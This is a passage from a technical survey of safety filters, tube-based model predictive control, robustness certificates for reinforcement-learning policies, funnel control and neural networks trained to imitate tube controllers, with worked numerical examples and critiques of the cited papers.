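The proposed action u_L appears only in the objective, and the proof uses only the constraints. The guarantee therefore holds for an untrained policy, and even for an adversarial policy designed to crash the system. It depends on the filter and its model, so the same policy may break the limits without the filter.

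Wabersich and Zeilinger prove that for every choice of tightening, there is an error bound with the following property. If, with probability p, all model errors stay below the bound at every step, the system stays safe forever with probability at least p. This condition is much stronger than a 98% chance of staying below the bound at each step.

### The pendulum experiment

Wabersich and Zeilinger tested the filter on a simulated pendulum with limited torque, which had to reach 180 degrees without passing 185. The policy applied full torque in one direction and then in the other, and a random search adjusted when it switched. The terminal set was a region around the hanging position where the filter applied no torque, so every safe plan had to let the pendulum swing back down.

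The pendulum reached the upright position after eight episodes of 70 steps without breaking a limit. The same learning policy broke the limits when it ran without the filter. The filter intervened less often as the model improved. Wabersich and Zeilinger report that the optimisation ran in real time, but they give no solution times.

The margins in this example are large. Wabersich and Zeilinger chose a contraction factor of 0.99 for the squared distance, or about 0.995 for the distance itself, and their recursion adds 2% of each limit to the margin at the first step. After the plan's 20 steps, the margin takes up 38% of each limit. A 58-step plan would have no permitted states left at the end.

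Parts of the guarantee also depend on sampling instead of proof. Wabersich and Zeilinger used random simulations to choose the contraction factor and the margin, and took the error set from the model's predicted standard deviation. The model used powers of the angle up to the fifth, which can only approximate the sine in the pendulum's equation. The experiment shows that the filter can work with these approximations, but does not prove the error bound the theorem requires.

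### Choosing the feedback during operation

The first predictive safety filters for linear systems used the tube controller of Mayne, Seron and Raković, with a feedback gain fixed in advance. *Predictive safety filter using system level synthesis* (Leeman, Köhler and colleagues, 2022) instead optimises the feedback at every step.

Optimising the gain directly would make the problem nonconvex. *System level synthesis* avoids this by optimising the matrices that map each disturbance to its later effects on the state and the input. These matrices satisfy linear equations, so the filter's problem remains a quadratic programme. The proof still holds for any proposed action. Raković and Mayne had earlier optimised similar matrices offline to shape a fixed tube.

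Leeman and colleagues compared the filters on a double integrator with |u| ≤ 3, states between −5 and 5, and disturbances of up to 0.3 in each coordinate. The set of states from which the new filter can guarantee safety was much larger than the old filter's and almost as large as the largest possible set. In this example, most of the old filter's caution therefore came from its design rather than from the disturbance. The new filter also needed smaller changes to the proposed actions in the worst case. They calculated the worst case over all permitted proposals, so this comparison doesn't depend on a particular learned policy.

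The new filter takes longer to compute, averaging 65.7 milliseconds over 10,000 random states, compared with 4.8 for the older one. Leeman and colleagues therefore designed a third filter that needs no optimisation during operation. It stores a box of safe states and a backup feedback that, from any state in the box, returns the system to the box within a fixed number of steps. The filter accepts a proposed action if the next state is certain to lie in the box, and otherwise runs the backup. This check took 0.031 milliseconds. The box is smaller than the optimising filter's safe set, so this filter intervenes more.

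### Neural-network models

*Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues, 2026) presents UPSi, a filter for models made of several neural networks. Each network predicts the next state and the amount of random noise. Where the networks disagree, the model probably has too little data.

UPSi compares the predicted noise with the disagreement between the networks' predictions. For example, if the noise has a variance of 0.04 and the predictions have a variance of 0.01, noise accounts for 80% of the total variance. The filter allows only plans for which this share stays above a threshold. It computes a tube of ellipsoids around each plan, which grow to cover the noise and the error from linearising the networks.

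Frauenknecht and colleagues prove that the tube contains every state the system can reach, provided that wherever the share is above the threshold, the networks don't underestimate the noise and their average prediction has negligible bias. The proof relies heavily on the assumption about bias, because networks trained on the same data can agree and still be wrong. Frauenknecht and colleagues say that this assumption typically holds when the networks are large enough, but agreement alone doesn't prove it. The calculation also needs a bound on the noise and on how quickly the true dynamics vary across states.

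They tested the tube on a cart-pole, assuming they knew these constants, and all 100,000 simulated runs stayed inside it. They then used a simplified filter while training policies for a pendulum, a cart-pole and a drone with 12 state variables. The policies earned about as much reward as policies trained without a filter, and UPSi allowed substantially fewer violations than XMPSC, an earlier filter for the same kind of model. The improvement was larger for the cart-pole and the drone than for the pendulum. UPSi also found safe plans and changed the proposed actions more often than XMPSC did.

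The simplified version has no formal guarantee. It leaves out the linearisation error and the ancillary feedback, and it can relax limits when no safe plan exists. The tube can grow quickly on an unstable system because the prediction includes no feedback. Frauenknecht and colleagues name these simplifications and the slow optimisation as the main limitations, and leave real-time use and hardware tests to future work.

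### A filter trained without a model

Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, train the filter itself. For a linear system, the optimisation in an ordinary safety filter is a quadratic programme of the form

minimise ½yᵀPy + qᵀy subject to Hy + W_b x + b_b ≥ 0,

where y contains the planned inputs. The engineer normally calculates H, W_b and b_b from the system's matrices. Yin and colleagues instead learn them by reinforcement learning, with penalties for breaking a limit and for changing the proposed action. To save time, they run only a fixed number of solver steps, typically ten. The training requires a simulator, or a system that can break its limits without harm, because the filter learns from violations.

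They compared it with a standard predictive filter and with an ordinary neural network trained for the same job. An LQR controller proposed the actions. They added noise to these actions and raised its mean to make them more dangerous. The table gives results for a cart-pole, with 100 episodes per test. Each entry shows the share of steps that broke a limit, then the total squared change to the proposed actions.

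| Filter | Stabilising, mean noise 5 | Stabilising, mean noise 8 | Tracking, mean noise 5 | Tracking, mean noise 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.67% | 85.31% | 23.31% | 97.33% |
| Standard predictive filter | 0%; 175 | no solution | 68.08%; 693 | no solution |
| Ordinary neural network | 7.37%; 258 | 9.56%; 407 | 0%; 1,220 | 0.67%; 2,001 |
| Learned quadratic programme | 0%; 164 | 0%; 403 | 0%; 189 | 0%; 767 |

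The learned programme broke no limits in 100 episodes, though this result is compatible with a failure rate of about 3% per episode. It needed about 60,000 arithmetic operations per step, compared with 2.2 million for the standard filter.

The comparison is less favourable to the learned filter than it looks in the table. The standard filter used a linear model of the nonlinear cart-pole and no tube to cover the difference. In one tracking test, the standard filter did worse than no filter. It also failed when the solver found no plan, whereas Wabersich and Zeilinger's algorithm would have continued with a shorter plan. In a simulation of four water tanks, both filters kept the system within its limits, but the learned one changed the actions about four times as much at moderate noise.

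The standard filter also failed on the double integrator, even though the listed dynamics are linear and the noise entered only through the proposed actions. If the simulation matched the model, a correctly built filter could not lose feasibility, because the proof holds for every proposed action. Yin and colleagues blame the short planning horizon, but a suitable terminal set should remove that problem, so the cause may instead be the starting states, the terminal set or the numerical solver.

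Yin and colleagues also give a way to certify that, from any state in a chosen set X₀, the filter keeps the next state in X₀ whatever action is proposed. The method searches for a counterexample over all states x in X₀ and all proposed actions. In this search, the filter's optimisation is replaced by the algebraic conditions that an optimal solution must satisfy. The resulting problem is nonconvex, but a sum-of-squares relaxation can prove that no counterexample exists.

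The next state in this search is Ax + Bu, so the certificate requires A and B, even though the filter's training is model-free. The certificate also assumes linear dynamics without disturbances, so it doesn't cover the nonlinear cart-pole in the table. Requiring Ax + Bu to lie in X₀ ⊖ W would allow for bounded disturbances, but the certificate would still need A and B.

Another assumption is that the solver reaches the exact optimum. The engineer can run it until it converges, but the operation counts above would then no longer apply. The learned constraints must also have a solution at every state in X₀, because the search skips any state without one and could miss a failure there. The certificate checks only the next state, so the limits on the input need a separate check. Yin and colleagues report no computed certificate for any of their filters, so their evidence for safety comes from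 the simulations.

### Caution, lost reward and recovery

One objection to safety filters is that planning for the worst case at every step makes them too cautious. For the one-number system with |u| ≤ 0.2, the largest interval a filter can keep safe has a half-width of 1 − 5w̄. If the true bound is 0.1 but the engineer assumes 0.15 as a precaution, the half-width falls from 0.5 to 0.25. Better feedback, as in the filter of Leeman and colleagues, can remove the caution that comes from a crude tube. Only a better model or tighter error bounds can reduce the rest, which is why several of these methods update the model as data arrive.

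A filter may also lower the reward, since it replaces actions that the policy chose to earn it. The usual reply is that the policy can train with the filter in place and learn to avoid its interventions. The falling number of interventions in the pendulum experiment and the rewards reported by Frauenknecht and colleagues support this. In both cases, though, the policy could complete the task within the limits. When the best behaviour lies close to a limit, the margin will lower the reward however long the policy trains.

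Safety also doesn't imply progress toward the goal. In the one-number system without disturbances, a policy that always proposes 0.2 brings the state to 0.4, where the filter overrides the policy at every step. The state is safe there, but it stays at 0.4 and never moves closer to 0.

A more serious problem arises when a disturbance exceeds the assumed bound. The filter, like the tube controller for linear systems, may then find no safe plan of any length. *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) adds a recovery step for this case. Before filtering the action, the controller calculates the smallest relaxation of the state limits that makes a plan possible. It then solves the filter's problem with the relaxed state limits and the original input limits.

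Relaxing the limits alone gives the filter an action, but the system might never return to safety. Wabersich and Zeilinger therefore tighten the state limits a little more at each step of the plan, and add a penalty on the final state that a suitable controller can always reduce. They prove that the required relaxation then falls towards zero, so the state approaches the set where the original limits hold. They demonstrated the recovery in simulations of a two-dimensional linear system and a vehicle. The proof assumes an exact model and no further disturbances during the recovery, and it only covers recoveries that start within a certain region. The system may also break its state limits on the way back, so it could still collide with a wall that a limit represents.

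## 2020–2026: certificates for each step of a learned policy, and what they leave out

A safety filter uses a model of the system to check each action that a learned policy proposes. Machine-learning researchers often have the trained network but no such model, so they have asked how much a wrong observation can change the network's output. Zhang and colleagues addressed this with *per-step certificates*, which prove that at a given state, observation errors up to a certain size change the action by at most a stated amount, or not at all.

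### What the certificates prove

Let B(s) be the set of observations the policy may receive when the true state is s, for example every reading within 0.1 of s. Many policies choose from a short list of actions. The network gives each action a score Q, which estimates the total future reward after taking it, and the policy takes the action with the highest score. Zhang and colleagues bound how far any other action's score could rise above the chosen one's, over all observations in B(s). If the bound is zero or less for every other action, no observation in B(s) can change the choice.

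With continuous actions, such as motor torques, almost any error changes the action a little. For these, Zhang and colleagues compute a number U such that

‖π(ŝ) − π(s)‖ ≤ U for every observation ŝ in B(s),

where π is the policy. U is an action error bound η that holds at the single state s.

The calculation passes the whole set B(s) through the network, because trying out many observations would not prove either bound. For example, suppose a network has two hidden units, h₁ = max(0, x + 1) and h₂ = max(0, x + 2), and the output u = −1.7h₁ + h₂ − 0.3. Near x = 0 it computes u = −0.7x. If x can be anywhere in [−0.1, 0.1], then h₁ lies in [0.9, 1.1] and h₂ in [1.9, 2.1]. Combining these intervals as if they were independent gives |u| ≤ 0.27. The true bound is 0.07, because h₁ and h₂ rise and fall together. Better methods carry linear expressions in x through the network and find 0.07 exactly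 in this case. When a unit's input may lie on either side of zero, they enclose its output between two straight lines, which loosens the bound. Zhang and colleagues combine both techniques, which takes only a few times as long as running the network.

Everett, Lütjens and How (2020), in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, certify the quality of the action instead of its stability. During operation, the policy sees only an observation, and the true state could be anywhere near it. Their method, CARRL, bounds each action's score over all those nearby states and takes the action with the highest lower bound. Suppose "continue" scores between 2 and 10 and "swerve" between 5 and 7. CARRL swerves, even if "continue" scores 9 at the observed state. Knowing the true state could have raised the score by at most 10 − 5 = 5, and this difference is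 the certificate.

In simulations, CARRL recovered much of the performance that an ordinary policy lost because of wrong observations. But the certificate assumes that training has found the exact scores. If it had, losses of at most g per step would add up to at most g/(1 − γ) over the episode, where γ is the *discount factor* by which rewards lose weight with each step. However, exact scores already account for the dynamics, because they reflect everything that follows from an action. A trained network only estimates these scores, and CARRL does not bound the error of the estimate.

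The error bound on the observation can also be a weak point. For a sensor with Gaussian noise, Everett and colleagues suggest a bound of two standard deviations, which covers about 95% of readings. The chance that 100 independent readings all fall within that bound is less than 1%.

### From single steps to a whole episode

If every action in an episode has a certificate that observation errors cannot change it, and nothing else in the episode is random, the errors have no effect. Zhang and colleagues achieved this in the video game Pong, where an error could change each pixel's brightness by up to 1/255 of its range. An ordinary policy won 21–0 without errors and lost 0–21 under attack. A policy trained with their method won 21–0 under attack, and every action in the test episodes had a certificate. A policy trained with another version of the method also won 21–0 under attack, although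 none of its actions had a certificate. A missing certificate can therefore mean either that the policy is vulnerable or that the bound is too loose.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that even the result for Pong covers only the starting conditions they tested. When some actions lack a certificate, one has to try every action that an error could cause, and then every action that could follow. With n uncertified states and m possible actions at each, this takes mⁿ runs (the paper mistakenly gives nᵐ). In the game RoadRunner, 47.5% of the actions had certificates, so 100 steps would contain about 52 uncertified states. Two possible actions at each would give about 4.5 quadrillion sequences. Zhang and colleagues call the search impractical and leave certificates for the total reward to future work. They add that continuous actions would require knowing how a bounded change in the action affects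 the reward, which depends on the dynamics.

They do prove one bound on the reward that requires no dynamics. It applies to policies that choose their actions at random, with probabilities that depend on the observation. Let D be the most that an observation error can change these probabilities at any state, from 0 for no change to 1 for no overlap. If no single reward exceeds R in size, the errors reduce the expected discounted reward by at most

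2(1 + γ/(1 − γ)²) R D.

For γ = 0.99, this bound is about 19,800RD. The total discounted reward lies between −100R and 100R, so no loss can exceed 200R, and the bound is informative only if D is below about 0.01. For a deterministic policy, D is 1 if an error can change the action in even one state.

The bound also compares the policy's reward under errors only with the same policy's reward without them. In a three-state example by Zhang and colleagues, the optimal policy earns 100 without errors and nothing under the worst errors. A policy that ignores its observations and acts at random earns 50 either way, so its loss is zero.

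### A tighter certificate for a less safe policy

The one-number system x⁺ = 1.2x + u + w shows what a per-step certificate can miss. Let w be zero for now, and let the observation be wrong by d, with |d| ≤ 0.1. A policy with gain k applies u = −k(x + d), so

x⁺ = (1.2 − k)x − kd.

With k = 0.7, the observation error changes the action by up to 0.07. The closed loop halves every deviation at each step, so a state that starts at 0 drifts by at most 0.07/(1 − 0.5) = 0.14. With k = 0.15, the action changes by at most 0.015, so the per-step certificate is almost five times tighter. But each deviation now grows by 5% per step. A constant error of d = −0.1 takes the state to 0.3(1.05ⁿ − 1) after n steps, or about 39 after 100 steps.

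Other gains follow the same pattern. The last column also allows disturbances of |w| ≤ 0.1.

| Gain k | Action error bound η | Factor on deviations | Largest drift in 100 steps, w = 0 | Largest drift in 100 steps, \|w\| ≤ 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 | 41 million |
| 0.15 | 0.015 | 1.05 | 39 | 300 |
| 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.7 | 0.07 | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.34 |
| 1.2 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
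| 2.0 | 0.2 | −0.8 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

The policy with gain 0 ignores its observations and gets a perfect certificate, but even the smallest disturbance makes the state diverge. As the gain rises from 0.15 to 1.2, the certificate gets looser while the drift gets smaller. A per-step certificate limits how strongly the policy responds to its observation, but this system is unstable without control, so the policy must also respond strongly enough to stabilize it. The gain has to lie between 0.2 and 2.2, and the certificate can only help with the upper limit.

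Drift is easier to bound when the system is stable on its own. If the coefficient were 0.8 instead of 1.2, the system under any policy whose action changes by at most 0.1 per unit of state would multiply any deviation by at most 0.9 at each step. A tight certificate that holds at every state would then be enough to bound the drift, given the dynamics.

Zhang and colleagues penalise changes in the action during training. Because the policy also has to earn its reward, this need not lead to weak feedback, and the penalty mostly helped in their experiments. On a simulated inverted pendulum, which is unstable without control, an ordinary policy's reward fell from 1,000 to 92 under the strongest attack they tried, while a policy trained with the penalty kept the full 1,000. These tests don't rule out a worse attack.

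### Turning an action error bound into a tube

Tube theory can convert a bound on the action into a bound on the drift. Suppose the policy would apply the tube controller's input v + K(x − z) if it saw the true state, and that the observation error changes this by some a with |a| ≤ η. The tube's equation for the deviation then gains one term, Ba:

e⁺ = (A + BK)e + Ba + w.

The action error enters just as the disturbance does. Let U_η be the set of action errors of size at most η. The designer replaces W with the larger set W ⊕ BU_η and computes the cross-section E as before, so that

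(A + BK)E ⊕ W ⊕ BU_η ⊆ E.

The plan must keep the state in X ⊖ E and the input in U ⊖ (KE ⊕ U_η), because the action error also uses up some of the input range. For a nonlinear system with the tube recursion s⁺ = ρs + w̄, the designer adds to w̄ the largest effect that an action error of size η can have on the next state.

In the one-number system with gain 0.7, W has half-width 0.1 and the action error adds 0.07, so the tube's half-width grows from 0.2 to 0.17/0.5 = 0.34. If the limits are |x| ≤ 1 and |u| ≤ 1, the plan must keep |z| ≤ 0.66 and |v| ≤ 0.69, compared with 0.8 and 0.86 when the observations are exact. With gain 0.15, η is smaller, but a tube of half-width r would have to satisfy 1.05r + 0.115 ≤ r. No positive r does, so the calculation correctly finds no tube.

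The bound η has to hold throughout the tube, but the size of the tube depends on η. In this example, a certificate of 0.07 that is valid only for |x| ≤ 0.3 is not enough around z = 0, because the tube extends to 0.34. If the policy reacts more erratically far from the plan, so that η = 0.07 + 0.4r on the set |x| ≤ r, the condition 0.5r + 0.1 + η ≤ r requires r ≥ 1.7. If η grows as 0.07 + 0.5r, no r satisfies the condition. Certifying only the states that a policy visited in a test is not enough, since the true state can be anywhere in the tube.

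The conversion therefore needs several things besides η:

- the dynamics, because A and B determine how far an action error moves the state and what happens to the deviation afterwards
- a bound on the disturbance, since wind or friction acts on the system even when the observation is perfect
- feedback that shrinks deviations, which here means a gain between 0.2 and 2.2
- an invariant set for the enlarged disturbance, within the region where η holds
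- enough room inside the limits; if |u| ≤ 0.2, for example, the correction of up to 0.31 that the tube needs with gain 0.7 is not available

A per-step certificate provides none of these. Later researchers have either trained networks to stay within a chosen η of a tube controller or, without using η, computed an invariant set for the trained policy itself.

### Certifying the reward of a whole episode

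*Randomised smoothing* can certify a whole episode without equations for the system, by adding random noise to the observations. Suppose the policy adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every reading before acting on it. If a sensor error shifts a reading by 0.1, the noisy reading has nearly the same distribution as it would without the error. The probability of each action therefore changes only slightly, and so does the probability of everything that follows, whatever the dynamics are.

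*CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) used this to derive the first certificates for the total reward. Errors of size ε at each of H steps have a combined size of ε√H (the square root of the sum of their squares), which is 1 for ε = 0.1 and 100 steps. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the median reward under errors is at least the 16th percentile of the noisy reward without errors, which one can estimate from test runs. The bound on the mean reward is much weaker, and in this example it subtracts 80% of the possible range from the mean without errors.

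Mu, Marcolino and colleagues (2023), in *ReCePS*, object that these certificates do not cover errors that react to what happens during the episode. Even an ordinary sensor whose error depends on the state would be excluded. Kumar, Levine and Feizi proved a bound in 2021 that covers such errors, and Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *CAMP in the Odyssey*, build on it. Let τ be the combined size of all errors in an episode and σ the standard deviation of the noise. If the noisy policy reaches a certain reward with probability p when there are no errors, it reaches it with probability at least

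Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − τ/σ)

when there are, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A success rate of 95% is then still at least 74% if τ = σ, but only 36% if τ = 2σ and 9% if τ = 3σ.

Unlike per-step certificates, these can distinguish the two gains. When the observations have noise of standard deviation 1, the state's standard deviation settles at about 0.8 under gain 0.7, but reaches about 62 after 100 steps under gain 0.15. Any reward that depends on staying near 0 would reveal the second policy's drift in the test runs.

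However, the policy with gain 0.7 never drifts by more than 0.14 when its observations are wrong by up to 0.1 and there is no other disturbance, but to get the reward certificate it has to work with noise ten times as large as the error. The certificate also weakens as the episode gets longer. An error of 0.1 at each of 10,000 steps has a combined size of 10, so the same guarantee would require ten times as much noise. The tube's bound is the same for any number of steps. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the certified reward drops quickly as the permitted error grows, and that it is far below what the same policy earns without noise. Their training method, which rewards the policy for being easier to certify, achieves up to twice the certified reward of earlier methods.

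A bound on the reward also does not bound the state. Suppose a drift of x costs x² per step, and the certificate limits the total cost to 1. A drift of 0.1 for 100 steps meets that limit, but so does a drift of 1 for a single step, which could mean a collision. If the certificate limits only the expected cost, rare runs can drift even further.

One possible reply is to choose a reward that measures safety directly, such as 1 if the state stays within its limits throughout an episode and 0 otherwise. The formula above becomes a lower bound on the probability of staying safe, still without a model. This guarantee is about the path, but it comes from test runs rather than from a bound on the disturbance. To estimate probabilities to within 1.6 percentage points at 99% confidence, the method of Wang and colleagues needs about 10,000 noisy episodes, including any in which the system fails. The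 guarantee applies only if the starting states and disturbances in operation follow the same distribution as in the tests. Stronger wind than in the tests would invalidate it, just as it would invalidate a tube whose W is too small to include that wind.

Mu and colleagues refine the calculation by using convex optimisation to find the lowest expected reward among all distributions of episodes that are close enough to the noisy one. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) extends this to an objective that subtracts a penalty for variable rewards, so that a few disastrous episodes count for more. Li and colleagues find that training with such a penalty generally raises the certified bound, especially for large errors, but that too strong a penalty lowers it again. Their derivation assumes that the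 error occurs only at the first step, which they justify by noting that an initial error affects everything that follows. This justification seems weak when a policy corrects early mistakes but cannot correct one made just before landing.

Wu and colleagues also offer a certificate for deterministic systems that doesn't rely on averages over noisy episodes. It finds the actions an error could cause at each state, follows every resulting branch, and reports the lowest total reward. Zhang and colleagues considered this search impractical, but Wu and colleagues shorten it by discarding branches that cannot affect the result and reusing earlier results. In the game Freeway, the certified reward often equalled the reward under actual attacks. In Pong, the method could certify only very small errors. The search visits the actual states, so it could check limits on them as well as the reward. The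 system must be resettable so that every branch can be run, which in practice means using a simulator.

### Learning a model in order to certify

A certificate for a whole episode needs a model of the dynamics. In *Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation*, Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri (2023) present CAROL, a framework that learns this model alongside the policy. CAROL starts from a known state and follows a set of possible states through the model, enlarging the set at each step to cover observation errors and the model's own error.

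They illustrate the calculation with the system s⁺ = s + a + noise, the policy a = s, a reward of s + a at each step and an observation error of up to 0.5. Starting at s = 1, the policy may observe anything from 0.5 to 1.5, so the next state lies between 1.5 and 2.5, apart from the noise. The policy then observes something between 1 and 3. The expected total reward over both steps is between 4 and 8, compared with 6 without errors. The certificate is the sequence of sets, a kind of tube.

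Plain intervals work well here because the action and the state increase together. With corrective feedback they give loose bounds, because they omit the link between a deviation and its correction. For the one-number system with gain 0.7, a state interval of half-width r allows actions of up to 0.7(r + 0.1). If these actions are treated as independent of the state, the next half-width is 1.2r + 0.7r + 0.07, so the interval nearly doubles at each step. After ten steps the bound is 48, although the true drift cannot exceed 0.14. The same calculation gives a bound of only 0.8 for the unsafe gain of 0.15. Keeping the state and the correction together, as the equation for e does, avoids this problem.

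CAROL assumes worst-case observation errors but averages over the environment's randomness, so its certificate covers the expected reward, not the reward on every path. Its theorem subtracts an allowance for the chance that the model's error exceeds its bound. If that chance is 1% at each step, the allowance over 100 steps is 63% of a fixed constant. At 0.1%, it is about 10%. Yang and colleagues measure the size and probability of the model's error during training. As with other learned models, the bound may not hold in states the system rarely visited.

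On four simulated walking and running robots, CAROL's certified rewards were much higher than those of two earlier robust training methods, and its rewards under actual attacks were comparable.

### Funnel control without an identified model

Ilchmann and colleagues introduced a different kind of funnel in 2002. In *funnel control*, the designer chooses how the error limit shrinks over time, and the feedback strengthens as the error approaches that limit. The controller needs no numerical model of the system.

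Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2026), in *Learning Input-Constrained Funnel Controllers from State Trajectory Data*, describe a closely related version. For a state x that must stay within a half-width ρ, let ξ = x/ρ and apply

u = −K atanh(ξ) / (ρ(1 − ξ²)).

For K = ρ = 1, the correction is about 0.7 halfway to the edge, 7.7 at 90% of the distance and 133 at 99%. A finite outward push cannot take the state across the edge, even if the designer does not know how large the push is, because the correction exceeds the push before the state gets there.

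This controller bounds the drift without a model, but its designer must know which way each input moves the state. If someone connected the motor backwards, the feedback would drive the state out of the funnel. For systems with several inputs, the usual condition is that the matrix multiplying the input has a positive definite symmetric part.

The actuator must also be strong enough to keep the state inside the funnel. Consider the system ẋ = 0.2x + u + w with |w| ≤ 0.1, which is similar to the one-number system but runs in continuous time. At the edge of a funnel of constant half-width ρ, the outward push can reach 0.2ρ + 0.1. If |u| ≤ 0.2, the controller can therefore hold a funnel of half-width at most 0.5, and a shrinking funnel needs extra force. The engineer needs bounds on the dynamics and the disturbance after all to check this condition.

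The argument also requires continuous feedback and accurate measurements. A digital controller that acts once per step cannot raise its gain indefinitely. For example, in the discrete-time system x⁺ = 1.2x + u, any gain above 2.2 makes the state diverge. Near the edge of the funnel, a measurement error can put the observed state outside the funnel, where the formula is undefined.

Trakas and colleagues handle limited force by replacing the model-free design with one that assumes an approximate model with known error bounds. They learn both the funnel and the feedback gain from recordings of the state under a good controller. One of their theorems guarantees that the state stays in the funnel if the actuators have enough force to cover the shrinking of the funnel, the model's drift and the largest correction all at once. Another instead requires the recordings to be dense enough near the edge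 of the funnel and the dynamics to vary slowly enough between them.

Trakas and colleagues tested the method on a simulation of two connected water tanks, using 30 recorded runs. From 20 new starting points, the water levels stayed inside the learned funnels and the inputs stayed within their limits of 6 and 5. The first theorem may not cover this test, because at the setting where the search for a funnel begins, the shrinking of the funnel alone would require an input limit of about 14. Trakas and colleagues note that their condition can be conservative. In the same simulation, a model-free controller brought the levels close to their targets but left a small permanent error, because it lacked information about how much water was flowing out.

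## 2018–2026: neural networks trained to copy a tube controller

A per-step certificate limits how far an observation error can change a policy's action, but it cannot make up for feedback that lets deviations grow. Training a network to copy a tube controller is one way to give it suitable feedback. This is *imitation learning*, in which the network learns from an expert's examples instead of a reward, and here the expert is a program. The copy can also run faster. A model predictive controller solves an optimisation problem at every step, which can take too long on a fast robot or a cheap processor, whereas a small network needs only a few thousand multiplications. However, the copy is never exact, and its errors act on the system like an extra disturbance.

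### A controller that tolerates errors in its copy

In *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018) first design an MPC that respects the limits even if every control input is wrong by up to a chosen bound η. They then train a network to reproduce the MPC's control inputs. If the two controllers never differ by more than η at the states the system reaches under the network, the MPC's guarantees also hold for the network.

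The margins follow the recursion for nonlinear tubes, with the input error as the disturbance. Hertneck and colleagues tried the method on a simulated chemical reactor with two state variables, temperature and concentration, which the controller has to hold at an unstable operating point. The feedback shrinks deviations by only about 0.4% per step, and each plan covers 180 steps. They allowed an input error of up to η = 0.0051, about 0.25% of the input's range. Even this small error takes up 27% of the state limits by the end of the plan. An older method, which bounds the growth of errors without assuming that feedback shrinks them, would have required an error of at most 10⁻⁴¹, which no trained network could achieve.

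They computed the MPC's input at 1.6 million states and trained a network with 102 hidden units on the results. They checked the network with a statistical test rather than a proof. They drew 34,980 random starting states, simulated the reactor under the network from each one, and compared the network's input with the MPC's at every state along the way. A run passed if the difference never exceeded η, and 99.87% of runs passed. By *Hoeffding's inequality*, the chance that the observed share of passing runs differs from the true share by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2pε²) for p independent runs. Setting this bound to 1% gives ε = 0.0087. With 99% confidence, the network therefore keeps the reactor stable and within its limits from at least 99% of starting states drawn in the same way.

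About 45 runs failed the test, though they may not have broken any limit, since an error above η can be harmless. The guarantee does not identify which starting states lead to failures, and it holds only for a reactor that behaves like the simulation. The 99% figure is cautious because Hoeffding's inequality does not account for how rare the failures were. An exact binomial calculation on the same runs would support about 99.8%.

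The whole procedure took roughly 500 hours on a four-core PC. The trained network computed each action in 3 milliseconds, while the MPC took 0.71 seconds. The reactor needs a new input every 0.1 seconds, so of these two implementations only the network was fast enough.

The engineer can also check the network while it is running. In *Approximate non-linear model predictive control with safety-augmented neural networks* (2023), the network outputs a whole sequence of inputs, and the controller applies a safe alternative whenever that sequence breaks the MPC's constraints. As with the predictive safety filter, the guarantee is deterministic and does not depend on how well the network has learned. A poor network only makes the controller use the alternative more often. Designing the MPC to tolerate input errors also helps, because more of the network's sequences then satisfy the constraints.

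### An error bound from the spacing of the samples

Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, replace the statistical test with a calculation. Let x be any state and x* a nearby state from the training data. Suppose that the MPC's action changes by at most L_MPC per unit of distance and the network's by at most L_NN, and that the two differ by at most ε_D at the training states. We can get from the MPC's action at x to the network's action at x in three steps: to the MPC's action at x*, then to the network's action at x*, then to the network's action at x. Adding up the largest possible changes gives

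‖π_MPC(x) − π_NN(x)‖ ≤ (L_MPC + L_NN)‖x − x*‖ + ε_D.

If the training states are close enough together, the right-hand side is below η everywhere.

Their example is a simulated reactor with one input and a state of four concentrations. They set η = 0.05, which is 10% of the input's range, and used L_MPC = 3.15, L_NN = 3.5 and ε_D = 0.01. Every state must then lie within 0.04/6.65, or about 0.006, of a training state. Each concentration can vary over a range of 0.4, and covering the relevant region this densely took 6,417,883 samples. The network has only three hidden layers of 32 units.

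The mean computing time per action fell from 20.73 to 0.59 milliseconds, and the longest from 85.79 to 1.85. This reactor needs a new input only every 30 seconds, so the MPC was already fast enough, and the time saved would matter only on a faster system or a much weaker processor. In 100 simulated runs with small random disturbances, the network broke no limits, and its largest difference from the MPC was 0.00086. The bound of 0.05 is 58 times as large, so it is very loose in this case.

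The inequality is proven, but some of the numbers in the example are estimates. Alsmeier and colleagues enforce the limit on L_NN during training, and they measured ε_D at every training state, where it was only 0.0014. However, they estimated L_MPC from small differences at 10,000 states, and the MPC's action may change more steeply between those states. With the measured ε_D, the bound of 0.05 would still hold if the true L_MPC were as high as 4.6. The MPC's action can also jump between neighbouring states when a different plan becomes optimal. The theorem therefore requires a training state in the same smooth region as x, and Alsmeier and colleagues acknowledge that dense sampling alone does not ensure this.

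The method's main limitation is that the number of samples it needs grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Computing the MPC's action takes 20.73 milliseconds per sample, so 6.4 million samples take about 37 hours on one processor thread. A system with three times as many state variables, such as a quadrotor with 12, would need about 6.4 million cubed, or more than 10²⁰, samples at the same density.

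The length of the plan is also limited, because this MPC tightens its constraints without an ancillary feedback. The calculation assumes that deviations can grow by 11% at every step. In the reactor example, the margins take up a quarter of the permitted range by the last step of a 10-step plan, and a plan of a little over 20 steps would leave no permitted states. Alsmeier and colleagues note that an ancillary feedback could slow or stop this growth if it makes deviations shrink.

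### Using the tube to choose the training data

A drone that follows one path visits only a small part of its state space, so most states in a dense grid would be of little use for training. Tagliabue and How (2023), in *Efficient Deep Learning of Robust Policies from MPC*, record a single flight under a tube controller and take extra training states from the tube around that flight.

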